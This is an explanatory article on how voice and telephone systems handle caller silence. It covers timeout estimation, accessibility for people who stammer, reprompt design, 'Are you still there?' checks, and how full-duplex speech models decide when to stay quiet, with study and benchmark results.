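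A better solution is to collect the missing data by setting a timeout of, say, 30 seconds on a small random sample of calls and counting the answers that arrive after the seventh second. The sample should be no larger than the estimate requires, because some lost callers will wait longer. Many logs already contain a clue that operators can use without an experiment. If a caller begins reading out digits 0.3 seconds into a reprompt, the digits are almost certainly a late answer to the original prompt, because nobody could have answered the reprompt so quickly. Many such collisions at one question suggest that its timeout is too short.

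A caller who hangs up before the timeout, say after 4 seconds, is also a censored observation, but one that is harder to analyze. The usual methods assume that the reason for the cut-off is unrelated to how long the person would have taken to answer. This is true of a fixed timer but may not be true of hang-ups, since people who hang up are probably less likely than others to have been about to answer.

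### The chance that a silent caller will still answer

With estimates of p and F, an operator can work out what a given length of silence implies. At t seconds, two groups are still silent. The first is those who will answer but have not done so yet, a share p(1 − F(t)) of all callers. The second is those who will never answer this prompt, a share 1 − p. The chance that a silent caller will still speak is the first group divided by both groups together:

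p(1 − F(t)) / [p(1 − F(t)) + 1 − p]

Suppose 90% of callers will eventually answer (p = 0.9) and a caller has been silent for 7 seconds. At a simple menu, nearly everyone who is going to answer has done so by then, so let F(7) = 0.98. Callers who will still answer make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 of all callers, and those who never will make up 0.1, so the chance that a silent caller will still answer is 0.018 / 0.118, or about 15%. When the prompt asks for the reference number on a bill, let F(7) = 0.40. Callers who will still answer then make up 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 of all callers, and the chance is 0.54 / 0.64, or about 84%. After 7 seconds of silence, a caller therefore probably needs help at the menu but more time to find the reference number.

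The result is sensitive to p, which is harder to estimate than F. If 99% rather than 90% of callers to the menu eventually answer, the chance at 7 seconds rises from 15% to 66%. An operator who guesses p can therefore make the wrong decision even with an excellent estimate of F.

The formula gives the chance that the caller will ever answer, even minutes later. For the chance of an answer within the next s seconds, the numerator becomes p(F(t + s) − F(t)). If 70% of the people looking for the bill have answered by 17 seconds, a caller who is still silent at 7 seconds has a 0.27 / 0.64 chance, or about 42%, of speaking in the next 10. That may be low enough to justify a brief reassurance, but probably not a transfer.

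Whether to keep waiting also depends on how bad each mistake would be. *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) applies this idea to end-of-turn detection. Its system assigns a penalty to each possible turn-taking error and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, which made it respond significantly faster on a deployed service. The same approach gives a rough rule for no-input timeouts. If interrupting someone who was about to answer is three times as bad as making a lost caller wait a little longer, the system should reprompt once the chance of an answer drops below one in four. By that rule, it would reprompt at the menu after 7 seconds and keep quiet during the search for the bill.

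### Callers whom a common timeout fails

Witt-Ehsani's method assumes that response delays are independent and come from the same distribution, so every caller is equally likely to be slow. This assumption affects which callers a 98% rule cuts off. In a call with ten questions, each with a timeout that cuts off the slowest 2% of answers, about 18% of callers will be cut off at least once and hardly anyone more than twice if slowness is random. If the slow answers all come from the same 2% of callers, the system will cut those callers off at every question, and they may never get through the call. The overall no-input rate is the same in both cases.

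People who stutter (or stammer, in British usage) often experience blocks, in which they know what they want to say but no sound comes out. *Getting Phone Calls Right*, a guide from the British Stammering Association (STAMMA), says blocks last several seconds or longer and are common at the start of a call. During a block, the voice activity detector detects no speech, so the no-input timer runs as though the caller had not tried to speak.

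STAMMA surveyed 356 people who stammer in September 2025 for its *2025 Report on Phone Accessibility* (2025). Of the respondents, 97% said they found it hard to start talking at the beginning of a call at least sometimes, and 94% had difficulty with words used to identify themselves, such as their name or date of birth. Difficulty with these words is a problem in automated systems because identification usually comes first and has only one accepted answer. Callers can't reword a surname the way they might replace "Thursday" with "the day after tomorrow".

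In the same survey, 24% reported problems with an automated voice system on their most recent call to a business. According to STAMMA, the system often interrupted callers before they had enough time to respond and asked them to repeat themselves. The 24% also includes people whose speech the system heard but failed to recognise, so it does not measure the effect of timeouts alone. The rate was presumably higher among callers who met an automated system, since some respondents must have reached a person directly. STAMMA recruited through its members and online community, which may have attracted people with bad experiences.

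Apple researchers have measured a related problem, which is speech recognisers cutting people off before they finish speaking. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter and ran the recordings through a consumer speech recogniser. The system often cut off more than 20% of utterances from people with moderate or severe stutters. Developers had largely tuned its end-of-speech detector on people who do not stutter and aimed for fast replies. Retuning the detector and making two other changes reduced cut-offs by 79.1% and lowered the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%.

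This is good evidence that timing settings can exclude people and that fairly small adjustments can help, but it concerns callers who have already begun to speak. For the no-input timer, Lea and colleagues cite a smaller study by Bleakley and others, in which 11 people who stutter used smart speakers at home for three weeks and had difficulties that included the device timing out.

There is less evidence on older callers. *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that older speakers tend to pause more often and for longer, and infers that this may cause trouble with timeouts and reprompts. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a study of Black older adults who asked a Google Home speaker about health, the device cut people off partway through their questions. When one participant mentioned being a borderline diabetic and asked about prevention, the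 device caught only the first half and replied with general facts about glucose intolerance. Participants felt they had to phrase their questions more carefully, which often made them pause and take longer. A caller who is cut off may slow down in response, and so become more likely to be cut off again.

*You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024) reports that the problem is worse for people with dementia, because they pause longer and more often mid-sentence and current voice assistants interrupt them too early.

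People speaking a second language need time to find words as well as to decide what to answer. *See what I'm saying?* (2020) compares native and non-native English speakers using voice assistants. Non-native speakers said the device reset or interrupted them before they had finished a request. One said that after thinking for a long time, "I have to wake up the machine again", and that the earlier command was wasted. *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction* (2020) links such interruptions to the longer planning that a second language requires.

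The native speakers in *See what I'm saying?* complained instead that the assistant took too long to respond. They meant the delay after they had spoken, so a longer no-input timeout would not have bothered them directly. Still, because the two groups' complaints differ, one set of timings is unlikely to please both. Most of the research comes from smart speakers, where a user who runs out of time can start again. On the telephone, running out of time may send the caller back to the start of a menu or end the call.

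### Timeouts that change with the question, the caller or a request to wait

The simplest adaptive timeout varies by question. Nuance explains that VoiceXML lets developers set a separate timeout for each prompt. Developers can get these values from Witt-Ehsani's method or set them by judgement. In a code example on Just AI's manual page *$dialer.setNoInputTimeout*, the program asks callers to leave a short spoken review and raises the timeout from the default 3 seconds to 15.

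A system can also predict the delay for a particular question. In *Modeling Student Response Times*, Benotti, Bhaskaran and colleagues used data from a mathematics tutoring service to model how long a student would normally need to answer a tutor's question, partly so that tutors would know when to prompt again. A long silence after a hard question would then be a weaker sign that the student needs a prompt than the same silence after an easy one. A telephone service could likewise wait longer after "When did you first notice the fault?" than after "What is your postcode?"

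Adapting the timeout to the caller would help people who are slow to answer every question. The W3C draft *Conversational Voice Systems* points out that VoiceXML 2.0's accessibility appendix already mentions letting users control the time before a timeout. But callers have to ask for the extra time, and someone who stammers can't do so by voice in the middle of a block. In STAMMA's *Why every phone call feels like a challenge*, a caller who stammers suggests letting people press a key to indicate that they might need longer.

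The opening menu at the Principality Stadium's contact centre in Cardiff invites callers to press 2 if talking isn't always easy for them and they would like the call handler to know. Kirsten Howells, STAMMA's deputy chief executive, reported in June 2026 that staff had become more comfortable with what sounds like silence at the start of a call. She advises human agents to tell a silent caller to take the time they need, then wait 30 seconds before asking them to tap the phone twice if they want the agent to stay on the line. An automated system with a 7-second timeout and three attempts would be close to hanging up by then. If a caller presses the key, an automated system could use a longer timeout for the whole call and, with the caller's permission, store the preference for the next one.

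Without such a signal, the system could estimate a caller's pace from earlier answers in the same call. Someone who took 5 seconds to answer "Is that correct?" will probably need more than 7 for an account number. Ward and Rivera's human operator similarly adjusted her speaking rate to each student's command of English, and they named adaptive timeouts as a subject for further work. The estimate will be poor at the first question, where many people who stammer have the most trouble, so a cautious system would start with a generous timeout and shorten it for callers who answer quickly.

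A request to wait is more informative than either the question or the caller's pace. A system that understands "hold on" can raise both its estimate of p and the delays it expects. Suppose that 98% of callers who say "hold on" come back, and that 70% of those do so within 40 seconds. By the formula above, a caller who is still silent at 40 seconds has a 94% chance of returning. If 98% of those who come back do so within two minutes, a caller who is still silent at that point has about an even chance of returning, and it becomes reasonable for the system to check whether anyone is there.

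Some systems adjust the wait at each pause. The agent in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* waits a short time, then uses a language model to score whether the speaker's words sound complete. If the score is high enough, it replies at once; otherwise it waits until a longer limit. At the setting that interrupts at most 10% of pauses, this shortened the average wait by just under 0.1 seconds compared with the fixed 1.38 seconds. The gain is statistically reliable but small, and the method helps little before the caller's first word, when there are no words to score. Some newer speech models use no fixed timer and decide continuously whether to talk.

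Users may not know these limits exist. In *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022), a study of Amazon's Echo smart speaker, the device either tried to transcribe background noise or closed the program if the user did not start talking in time. Some participants had expected it to wait until they spoke.

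## What to say when the caller does not answer

When the no-input timeout expires, the system has to act with no indication of why the caller is silent. It has eight main options, each of which suits some callers but hinders others.

| Option | Whom it helps | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | Callers who are thinking, searching or talking to someone else | Callers who are confused or waiting for the system to speak |
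| Repeat the question | Callers who missed it or did not know it was their turn | Callers who are thinking; confused callers gain nothing |
| Reword the question | Callers who did not understand it | Callers who are thinking, who may take it for a new question |
| Offer help | Callers who don't know what to say or where to look | Callers who know and have to sit through the explanation |
| Ask whether the caller is there | Callers who are searching or busy and can say so | Callers who can't speak at that moment |
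| Switch to key presses | Callers who don't want to be overheard, or whose speech the detector misses | Callers with their hands full |
| Transfer to a person | Callers who are confused or unwilling to answer | Callers who are still searching, and everyone in the queue if the line is dead |
| Hang up | Nobody on the call, though it frees a dead line | Anyone who is still there |

A system can also go on as if the caller had agreed, which is riskier because it acts on an answer nobody gave.

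The question the caller did not answer often narrows the choice of reprompt. *Moving Beyond 'I'm Sorry, I Didn't Get That'* (McKienzie, Greiner and Issar) includes two reprompts from a workshop of voice interface designers for a caller who says nothing when asked for an account number. If callers typically have a statement in front of them, the reprompt should tell them that the number is "in the blue box in the top left corner of your statement". If the company knows that some callers have no number to give, the reprompt should let them say "I don't have it".

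The article generally recommends a very short reprompt for a caller who tried to answer and failed, and examples or an explanation for one who doesn't know how to answer. It acknowledges that telling the two apart is the hard part. It also suggests that some silent callers may be "playing possum" in the hope of reaching a human agent. This advice is based on professional experience, and the article has no data on how well the reprompts work.

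### Three attempts, then a person

Google Cloud's *Voice agent design best practices* recommends that the agent repeat the question in the same words after the first no-input event. After the second, it may rephrase the question but must keep all its parts. After the third, it should pass the call to a person. Each "page", Dialogflow's term for a stage of the conversation, has its own count. With Dialogflow CX's default timeout of five seconds, a silent caller reaches a person after 15 seconds of silence plus the time it takes to play the question twice more.

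The sequence deals first with callers who missed the question and then with those who did not understand it. It also suits callers who stay silent on purpose to reach a human agent, since they only have to wait through three timeouts. It works badly for callers who have gone to another room to find a bill, because the agent may pick up before they return.

Google Cloud advises a longer timeout for questions that callers need time to answer. In its example of what can go wrong, an agent texts the caller a link about a travel pass and promises to play music while they read. The agent waits two seconds, then asks whether they would like to continue. The caller says "I'm still reading", and the agent asks whether they want to add the pass. A longer timeout would have prevented the first interruption, but to avoid the second, the agent also has to treat "I'm still reading" as a request for time.

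Other systems end the conversation. Dialogflow, on Google's older platform for Assistant apps, did so after a combined total of three no-match and no-input events. The sample code in Google's *Reprompts (Dialogflow)* responds to silence first with "What was that?", then with "Sorry I didn't catch that. Could you repeat yourself?" and finally with "Okay let's try this again later." The first two responses are odd because the user has said nothing to repeat.

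Parloa recommends that reprompts leave out the greeting and restate only the essential question. If the developer has not written a reprompt, the system repeats the last prompt. By default, it reprompts ten times before hanging up, so if the developer changes nothing, a caller could hear the same full prompt ten more times.

What the assistant does after its last attempt to get a reply probably matters more than the number of attempts. A caller who is transferred to a person can still finish the task, while one who is disconnected has to start again. But some transfers connect a human agent to a dead line. Asking whether anyone is there before transferring the call would filter out many of these, though it would also filter out callers who can't reply.

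### Same words or new ones

Unlike Google Cloud, Amazon's design guide for Alexa skills (the voice apps that run on its Echo speakers) recommends new wording or more detailed instructions in the first reprompt.

Han and Yeh (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Skills by Design Guidelines Using an Automatic Voice Crawler*, checked whether developers followed this advice. They chose 100 popular skills, ten from each of ten categories, and wrote a program that spoke to an Alexa device in a synthetic voice and transcribed the replies. To test for reprompts, the program opened a skill and said nothing. Two researchers independently judged whether the skill prompted again and whether it changed the wording. Han and Yeh collected the responses in late 2018 and excluded six skills because of account or permission problems.

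Of the remaining 94 skills, 74 reprompted, but only 23 of those changed the wording. For example, Amazon Story Time asked "Would you like to resume The Mouse and the Unicorn?" and, when no answer came, explained "you can say yes to resume or no to play the next story". The shopping skill Bring stayed silent.

The other 51 skills that reprompted broke Amazon's guideline but followed Google Cloud's advice, at least the first time they reprompted. There may also have been a good reason for some skills not to reprompt, since a few in the sample give one reply, such as a fact about cats, and exit without asking anything. The survey shows what developers built, but it can't show which wording gets more answers because the silent user was a computer program.

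Few experiments have tested what a voice assistant should say to a silent caller. Most research on recovery deals with callers who spoke but were not understood. Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander cite 2005 tests by Bohus and Rudnicky that compared strategies for handling such errors in a system for reserving conference rooms. Opfermann and Pitsch (2017), who studied reprompts in a scheduling assistant called Billie, cite an earlier study in which reprompts recovered from 83% of errors. They also note that after such errors users rephrase more often than they repeat themselves. A caller who has said nothing has no words to rephrase, so the 83% recovery rate may not apply to silence.

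In a more recent experiment, 50 people discussed careers or relationships with a text chatbot (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Hear You in Silence*). Participants rated the chatbot as more human-like, smoother and more interactive when it varied its pauses to suit the conversation than when its pacing was fixed. The experiment did not vary how the chatbot responded when the user was silent.

An operator could run the missing experiment on its own calls by randomly assigning reprompt wordings at a single question. One group should get no reprompt, because some callers would have answered a few seconds later anyway. If 60% of callers answer within 20 seconds of a repeated question and 55% answer in the same period without one, repeating the question has raised the answer rate by 5 percentage points. The operator would also need to count completed tasks and hang-ups, since a wording that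 gets a quick answer may still annoy people.

### When the reprompt meets the answer

A reprompt can start just as the caller begins to speak, for example when someone starts reading out an account number 0.3 seconds after the timeout. Nuance's *Using barge-in* explains that a platform with barge-in enabled, which lets callers interrupt a prompt, stops the prompt as soon as it detects speech or a key press. If the caller carries on, the recogniser gets the whole number and little harm is done. With barge-in disabled, the prompt plays to the end, and the system misses whatever the caller says over it.

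The trouble starts when the caller hears the system begin to speak and breaks off after "four seven" to listen. The prompt has also stopped, so each side is waiting for the other. The recogniser eventually rejects the fragment and the system plays an error message, perhaps just as the caller tries again. Nandini Stocker, a voice designer at Google, describes this kind of loop in an interview with Klie in *The Art and Science of Error Handling*. She considers an ordinary error message fairly harmless by comparison, because the caller at least knows what went wrong. It is worse when the caller answers the next question without having heard it.

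Shorter timeouts usually cause more collisions, defined here as answers that begin within half a second after the reprompt starts. For the open-ended question in Witt-Ehsani's patent, the mean delay before an answer was 3.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the delays fit a bell curve, about 11% of answers would collide with the reprompt at a three-second timeout, 7% at five seconds, and 1% at seven seconds.

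People also speak less fluently over a prompt. Heins, Franzke and colleagues (1997), in *Turn-Taking as a Design Principle for Barge-In in Spoken Language Systems*, had 20 adults try a spoken version of a call-blocking service. The participants interrupted the prompts in 46% of their interactions. They hesitated, repeated themselves or made false starts only 35 times, but 32 of those were during an interruption. Most of the interruptions were probably deliberate, since participants never gave a command before the prompt had mentioned it, and accidental ones might well cause more stumbling.

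The same study suggests how to word a reprompt to make collisions less likely. About nine in ten interruptions came at the end of a phrase or sentence, where a listener might expect a turn to speak. Stocker blames many collisions on prompts that ask a question, pause and then add instructions, because callers start to answer in the pause. The "blue box" reprompt that McKienzie and colleagues suggest could cause the same problem, because it asks for the account number before explaining where to find it. Putting the explanation first and the question last would avoid this.

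Some callers have already answered when the reprompt begins. Heins and colleagues found that in 151 of 1,895 interactions, the participant had spoken but the detector had missed it. The system treated these cases as silence and played a short reminder of the options. Detectors have improved since the 1990s, but they can still miss speech, so designers should not write reprompts that accuse callers of saying nothing.

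### A guess the caller can correct

Asking "Hello?" or "Are you still there?" may be useful even if the system can't understand the reply. Wallis (2021), in *Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)*, proposes an alternative to VoiceXML in which this check is the default response to silence. The argument has four premises:

1. People expect a question to get an answer, and when none comes they look for a reason. In one of Wallis's examples, a patient asks a doctor whether a treatment will affect having children. After 3.2 seconds of silence, the patient says "It will?", and the doctor confirms it.
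2. Callers know that a telephone conversation normally continues until the two sides have said goodbye. A caller who goes silent before then knows that the silence needs explaining.
3. Someone who hears a mistaken explanation of their own behaviour feels bound to correct it.
4. On the telephone, the obvious explanation for silence is a dead line, and "Hello?" puts that guess into words.

A caller who is still listening should say something when the system checks for them. In Wallis's example, the system reads out a card balance, waits three seconds and says "Hello?", and the caller replies "one minute". The system doesn't have to understand the reply, because waiting a little longer is a reasonable response to almost anything the caller might say. If nobody replies, TalkML hangs up, and Wallis expects a caller who ignored the check to think this is fair.

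A large body of research on human conversation supports the first two premises. The third is less certain when one side is a machine, and Wallis accepts that the caller has to go along with the pretence of talking to a person. The paper's experiment compared two phone services, one of which talked about its efforts to help, so it did not test the response to silence. Levow's account that callers say "hello?" to silent systems offers some indirect support, but it doesn't show how reliably callers answer when a system says "hello?" to them.

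Bakkum justifies the similar check in OpenAI's idle timeout by comparing it to a phone call between people, where we would check on someone who had gone quiet. The user may be silent because they do not know the model has finished speaking.

A "Hello?" check works only if the caller hears it, can reply and cares enough to do so, and the system detects the reply. A caller who has left the phone on a table to look for a bill will not hear it. TalkML would hang up on them, which they would probably think unfair. A caller who stammers may hear the check but be unable to speak, so the system should also accept a tap or a key press.

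A guess about why the caller is silent must also be harmless if wrong. Asking whether the line has gone dead blames nobody, so the caller can easily correct the mistake. "It sounds as though you don't want to confirm your identity" may offend a caller who was only looking for their passport, or make them hang up. If the caller answers "Yes, I'm here", the line isn't dead, but they could still be confused, thinking, searching or reluctant. A sensible next line would be "Take your time, or say 'help' if you're stuck."

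### Fetching the bill

Suppose a system asks for the reference number on a bill, and the caller takes the phone into the kitchen to look for it without saying anything. They are ready to read out the number 48 seconds after the prompt ends. The question takes three seconds to play. The table compares three policies, with a second version of the first, by how often the system breaks the silence and how long the caller then has to wait before they can give the number. (The times are invented.)

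| Policy | Interruptions | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every 7 seconds, no limit | 5 | 2 |
| Repeat every 7 seconds, hang up at the third no-input event | 3 | 60 |
| One check, then wait | 1 | 0 |
| Offer a call back in five minutes | 1, plus the return call | 277 |

If the system repeats the question after every seven seconds of silence, the reprompts start at 7, 17, 27, 37 and 47 seconds. The caller finds the bill during the fifth reprompt and waits two seconds for it to finish. With a limit of three no-input events, the system says goodbye at 27 seconds, while the caller is still searching. For the table, we assume that the caller then finds the bill, calls back and takes a minute to reach the same question.

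A system that checks only once asks after seven seconds of silence whether the caller is there. If the caller says "one minute", the system tells them to take their time and is still listening when they come back.

Under the third policy, the offer to call back takes six seconds and the caller accepts at 15 seconds. The phone rings at 315 seconds, and the caller needs another ten to pick up and hear the question again. By then it is 325 seconds, which is 277 seconds after they found the bill, although they could do something else for most of that time. If the bill were at the office, a call back the next day would be much better than holding the line.

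A single check is therefore best for this caller, but the ranking of the options could differ for others. Repeating the question takes only two seconds, but five interruptions in under a minute are a nuisance, and Levow warned designers against replacing confusing silences with irritating prompts. If the caller had left the phone in the hall, the check would have gone unanswered. The system should keep waiting even then, because a caller who has been asked this question is probably looking for the answer. If the line is dead, waiting keeps it open for longer.

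Amazon Lex lets a bot wait when a caller asks for more time. According to AWS, the bot says something like "Sure, let me know when you're ready" and then waits for a cue to continue. Developers can add a message such as "I'm still here" that repeats during the wait. AWS's *StillWaitingResponseSpecification* allows intervals of one second to five minutes and a total wait of up to 15 minutes. If the time runs out, the bot asks its question again.

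AWS's *Amazon Lex extends wait & continue feature in 10 new languages* (November 2025) announced support for languages including Spanish, Japanese and Cantonese, and gave the example of a customer who says "hold on a second" and goes to get a credit card. However, the caller has to ask for the time, and the caller in the kitchen said nothing until the system checked. If the bot first asked "Are you still there?", silent callers would have a chance to ask for more time.

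### Ending the call

A system that can choose to wait also needs a deadline for speaking, or it could stay silent indefinitely. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a planner that wakes at intervals and can say nothing each time until it reaches a deadline for renewing contact. For the missing bill, the deadline might be two minutes. If the caller still doesn't respond after the system speaks, it can reasonably prepare to end the call.

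*τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, has a rule for the reverse case, when the agent goes silent. Its simulated callers check twice whether the agent is still there, then show frustration and hang up with a line such as "I don't have time for this, goodbye". Two checks are also a reasonable minimum for an agent, since it has less reason than a caller to end the call quickly.

Before hanging up, the system should tell the caller that the call is about to end, give them a few seconds to stay on the line by speaking or pressing any key, and explain how to resume. It should also save whatever the caller has already entered. On an emergency line, it is not safe to hang up because of silence alone.

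The log should also show who ended the call. Cognigy's *USER_INPUT_TIMEOUT* describes an event that the platform records when its agent hangs up on an unresponsive caller, and the sample record gives the reason as "timeout". Without such an entry, an analyst could easily assume that the caller hung up.

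## Speech models that decide for themselves when to stay quiet

All the policies so far use a timer to determine when the system acts. Full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, don't need one because they decide many times a second whether to talk. OpenAI added such a model, GPT-Live, to ChatGPT in July 2026 and later released a developer version that works over the telephone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the model can "just stay quiet when you need a moment to think". Researchers have tested how well several such models stay quiet, but mostly during pauses of about a second.

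### A choice in every frame

Before language models, a voice system typically treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of the caller's turn. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* that this worked acceptably for commands and badly for everything else. OpenAI's earlier voice systems used a small turn detector to estimate when a turn had ended, and the much larger language model started work only after that estimate, according to Uberti and Malkani's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*. GPT-Live has no separate detector in the audio path.

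Moshi, an open model from the laboratory Kyutai, is a simple example of how this can work. It divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In every frame, it takes in the caller's latest sound and produces one text token, which is either part of a word or a filler that stands for no word. There are two kinds of filler, called padding and end-of-padding. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, measure the model's tendency to talk in a given frame as

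P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding)

If a caller says nothing for seven seconds, a system with a seven-second timer decides whether to speak only once, at the end, while Moshi decides about 87 times. Part of Moshi's timing comes from training on Fisher, nearly 2,000 hours of telephone conversations between people. Long silences are rare in ordinary conversation, so the training data probably included few examples of someone leaving the phone to look for a bill.

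Meaning-based turn detection is a compromise between a fixed timer and a full-duplex model. OpenAI's version sets a longer end-of-speech timeout the less finished the caller's words sound. *Class RealtimeAudioInputTurnDetection*, a reference page for programmers, lists maximum waits of eight, four and two seconds, depending on how quickly the developer wants the agent to respond. When the wait runs out, the detector normally triggers a reply, whatever the reason for the silence.

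A full-duplex model doesn't have to speak after eight seconds of silence, but developers have less control over when it speaks. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, list GPT-Live's speech and end-of-turn detection as internal and not configurable. An operator who finds that the agent interrupts people at the account-number question can't just raise a timeout from seven seconds to twelve. Developers can describe the pace they want in the agent's written instructions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, but that is less exact than setting a number of seconds.

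### Waiting through a short pause

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on eight conversational skills, including "Wait". The audio for the "Wait" task came from recordings of casual talk, meetings, interviews and customer service. In two versions of the task, the speaker pauses for 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, either within a sentence or between sentences, then carries on. In another, the speaker talks for at least three seconds without a real pause. A model passes if it says nothing longer than three words during the pause or, where there is no pause, during the speech. The language model GPT-5.4 then judges whether the tested model's later reply uses anything the speaker went on to say.

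The median pass rate for staying quiet was 94.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 reached 99.8%. The models varied much more in how often they then used the speaker's later words. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 95.7% of the trials it passed. FLM-Audio stayed quiet in 95.5% of trials but used the later words in only 18.3% of those. A caller who paused halfway through an account number would gain little if the assistant waited but then didn't use the remaining digits.

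A slow model can also pass by accident. If it needs a second and a half to reply, the pause is over before it starts speaking. This may explain some of the high scores, because the four commercial models were often late when the speaker had finished, starting a reply within the allowed time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases.

*People Making Conversation* uses a test that helps distinguish systems that choose to stay quiet from those that are slow to respond. The researchers took 300 pauses from unscripted English conversations, with a median length of just under a second. In each pause, the human listener had stayed silent and the speaker had then continued. The researchers gave each system the conversation up to the pause, played it the pause and the speech that followed, and recorded when it spoke.

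| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the speaker resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex (full-duplex) | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| Moshi (full-duplex) | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT Realtime, 0.3-second detector | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, 0.5-second detector | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT Realtime, meaning-based detector | 5% | 6% | 88% |

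(The last row covers 173 of the pauses. Some rows add up to less than 100%, partly because PersonaPlex and Moshi sometimes made sounds without words.)

Only the two full-duplex models regularly stayed silent, as the person had. They also broke into the pause more often than any other system, and when PersonaPlex did so, it started speaking a median of 0.2 seconds in. Grok broke in only 7% of the time because it was slow to respond, starting a median of 3.9 seconds after the pause began. Meaning-based detection, at the setting that waits longest, mostly delayed the reply.

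The comparison depends on how accurately the researchers labelled the human listeners' behaviour. When people checked 20 of the pauses labelled silent, they heard the listener make a short sound such as "mhm" in seven of them. The researchers also chose lively conversations, in which pauses may be shorter than on a service line.

### What sets a full-duplex model talking

Peng and colleagues studied what prompts these models to speak. They wrote 40 monologues about everyday topics and had synthetic voices read them. Within a topic, they changed only one utterance, which was a neutral sentence, a question to the model, a false claim or a plan to do something dangerous. The speaker then kept talking. The researchers cut the gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so that pauses would not invite a reply, and counted how often the model began to say at least four words within four seconds.

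PersonaPlex spoke after 10% of neutral sentences, 7% of false claims, 16% of dangerous plans and 34% of direct questions. When 1.5 seconds of silence followed a neutral sentence, it spoke 83% of the time. Another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, almost never spoke until the speaker stopped, and then spoke 98% of the time. Across seven versions of five model families, a false claim, a danger or a repeated sentence changed how often the model spoke by at most six percentage points. Telling Moshi and PersonaPlex in advance to interrupt if they heard something wrong or unsafe made little difference.

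In one exception, PersonaPlex's rate rose from 10% to 22% when the speaker could not think of a word. A caller who says "my number is…" may sound much the same, but no model can supply a stranger's account number. Even when the missing word was an ordinary one and the researchers gave PersonaPlex time to answer, only 36% of its replies contained it.

The same experiment included the longest silence in any of these tests of when models speak. The speaker said a neutral sentence and then stopped for ten seconds. PersonaPlex began talking in 98% of trials and Moshi in 37%. PersonaPlex's instructions may have encouraged this, because they described it as enjoying a good conversation. The operator of a telephone service would presumably write more reserved instructions.

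### Silence after the system's own question

A telephone agent needs to handle a silence that begins after it has asked the caller for something and may last half a minute. The pauses used by Dong and colleagues and in *People Making Conversation* last about a second and fall inside the speaker's turn. Peng and colleagues use ten-second silences, but these also follow the user's speech, and the model has not asked for anything.

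*DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test with a similar name to DuplexAct, comes somewhat closer. It tested 12 systems on "active silence", in which the system must say nothing throughout a marked interval. When the user asked for silence during the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Native Audio complied in 80.0% of trials, Qwen3.5-Omni in 46.3%, GPT Realtime 2.1 in 3.8% and PersonaPlex in none. The timing of the request could matter a great deal. Freeze-Omni complied in 88.8% of trials when a written profile set the rule beforehand, but in only 5.0% when the user asked partway through, as callers do when they say "hold on".

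An agent must also break a silence eventually, for example to ask whether the caller is still there. Xing and colleagues tested whether systems would speak first when only the context called for it, such as when an alarm went off. The best system made a suitable and timely remark in 8.8% of trials.

Other recent tests leave the same gap:

- In November 2026, Popoca Moran and colleagues tested GPT-Live on simulated calls about freight prices, but their recorded caller spoke again two seconds after the agent finished.
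- Simulated customers in *τ-Voice* may say "um, let me check... hold on..." when they forget an order number, but that instruction sets no length of silence to follow.
- *VideoFDB* (2026) scores whether a model stays quiet when a user looks away to think, which a telephone agent cannot see.

No test published by early December 2026 appears to measure what a model does during tens of seconds of silence after its own question.

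Waiting also uses up a full-duplex model's memory, because the model produces tokens in every frame even when nobody is talking. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* that one model, Raon-SpeechChat, ran out of room after about five minutes. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the latest four minutes, which led them to fall silent for long periods and later produce gibberish. Given only silence, they began producing gibberish after roughly two and a half times the length of the memory, or about ten minutes at the normal setting. Permanently keeping the first entry in memory prevented the gibberish in every test. A 30-second search is well within these limits, but the 15-minute wait that Amazon Lex allows would exceed them.

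### Rewarding good timing

Developers can train a model's timing directly. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with a model that already follows instructions. They take short windows from human conversations, each around a moment when one person spoke, and have the model produce four versions of that person's part. A formula scores each version, and training makes those that score above average more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps preserve its other abilities.

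The reward for a window is a weighted sum of four components:

R = λ₁·R(start) + λ₂·R(backchannel) + λ₃·R(yield) + λ₄·R(habits)

The weights λ set how much each component counts, and the first three apply only where the relevant event occurs.

- R(start) runs from 0 to 1 and rewards the model for starting to speak when the human did. Its formula is exp(−τ²/2σ²), where τ is how early or late the model was and σ is the tolerance. If σ were 0.5 seconds, a reply half a second late would earn 0.61 and one a full second late 0.14. A model that says nothing earns 0.
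- R(backchannel) also runs from 0 to 1. A backchannel is a short "mhm" or "yeah" that shows attention without taking over. The model earns 1 for speaking at the point where the human gave one, and less the further away it is.
- R(yield) runs from −1 to 0 and penalises the model for talking on after the user interrupts, beyond a short allowance.
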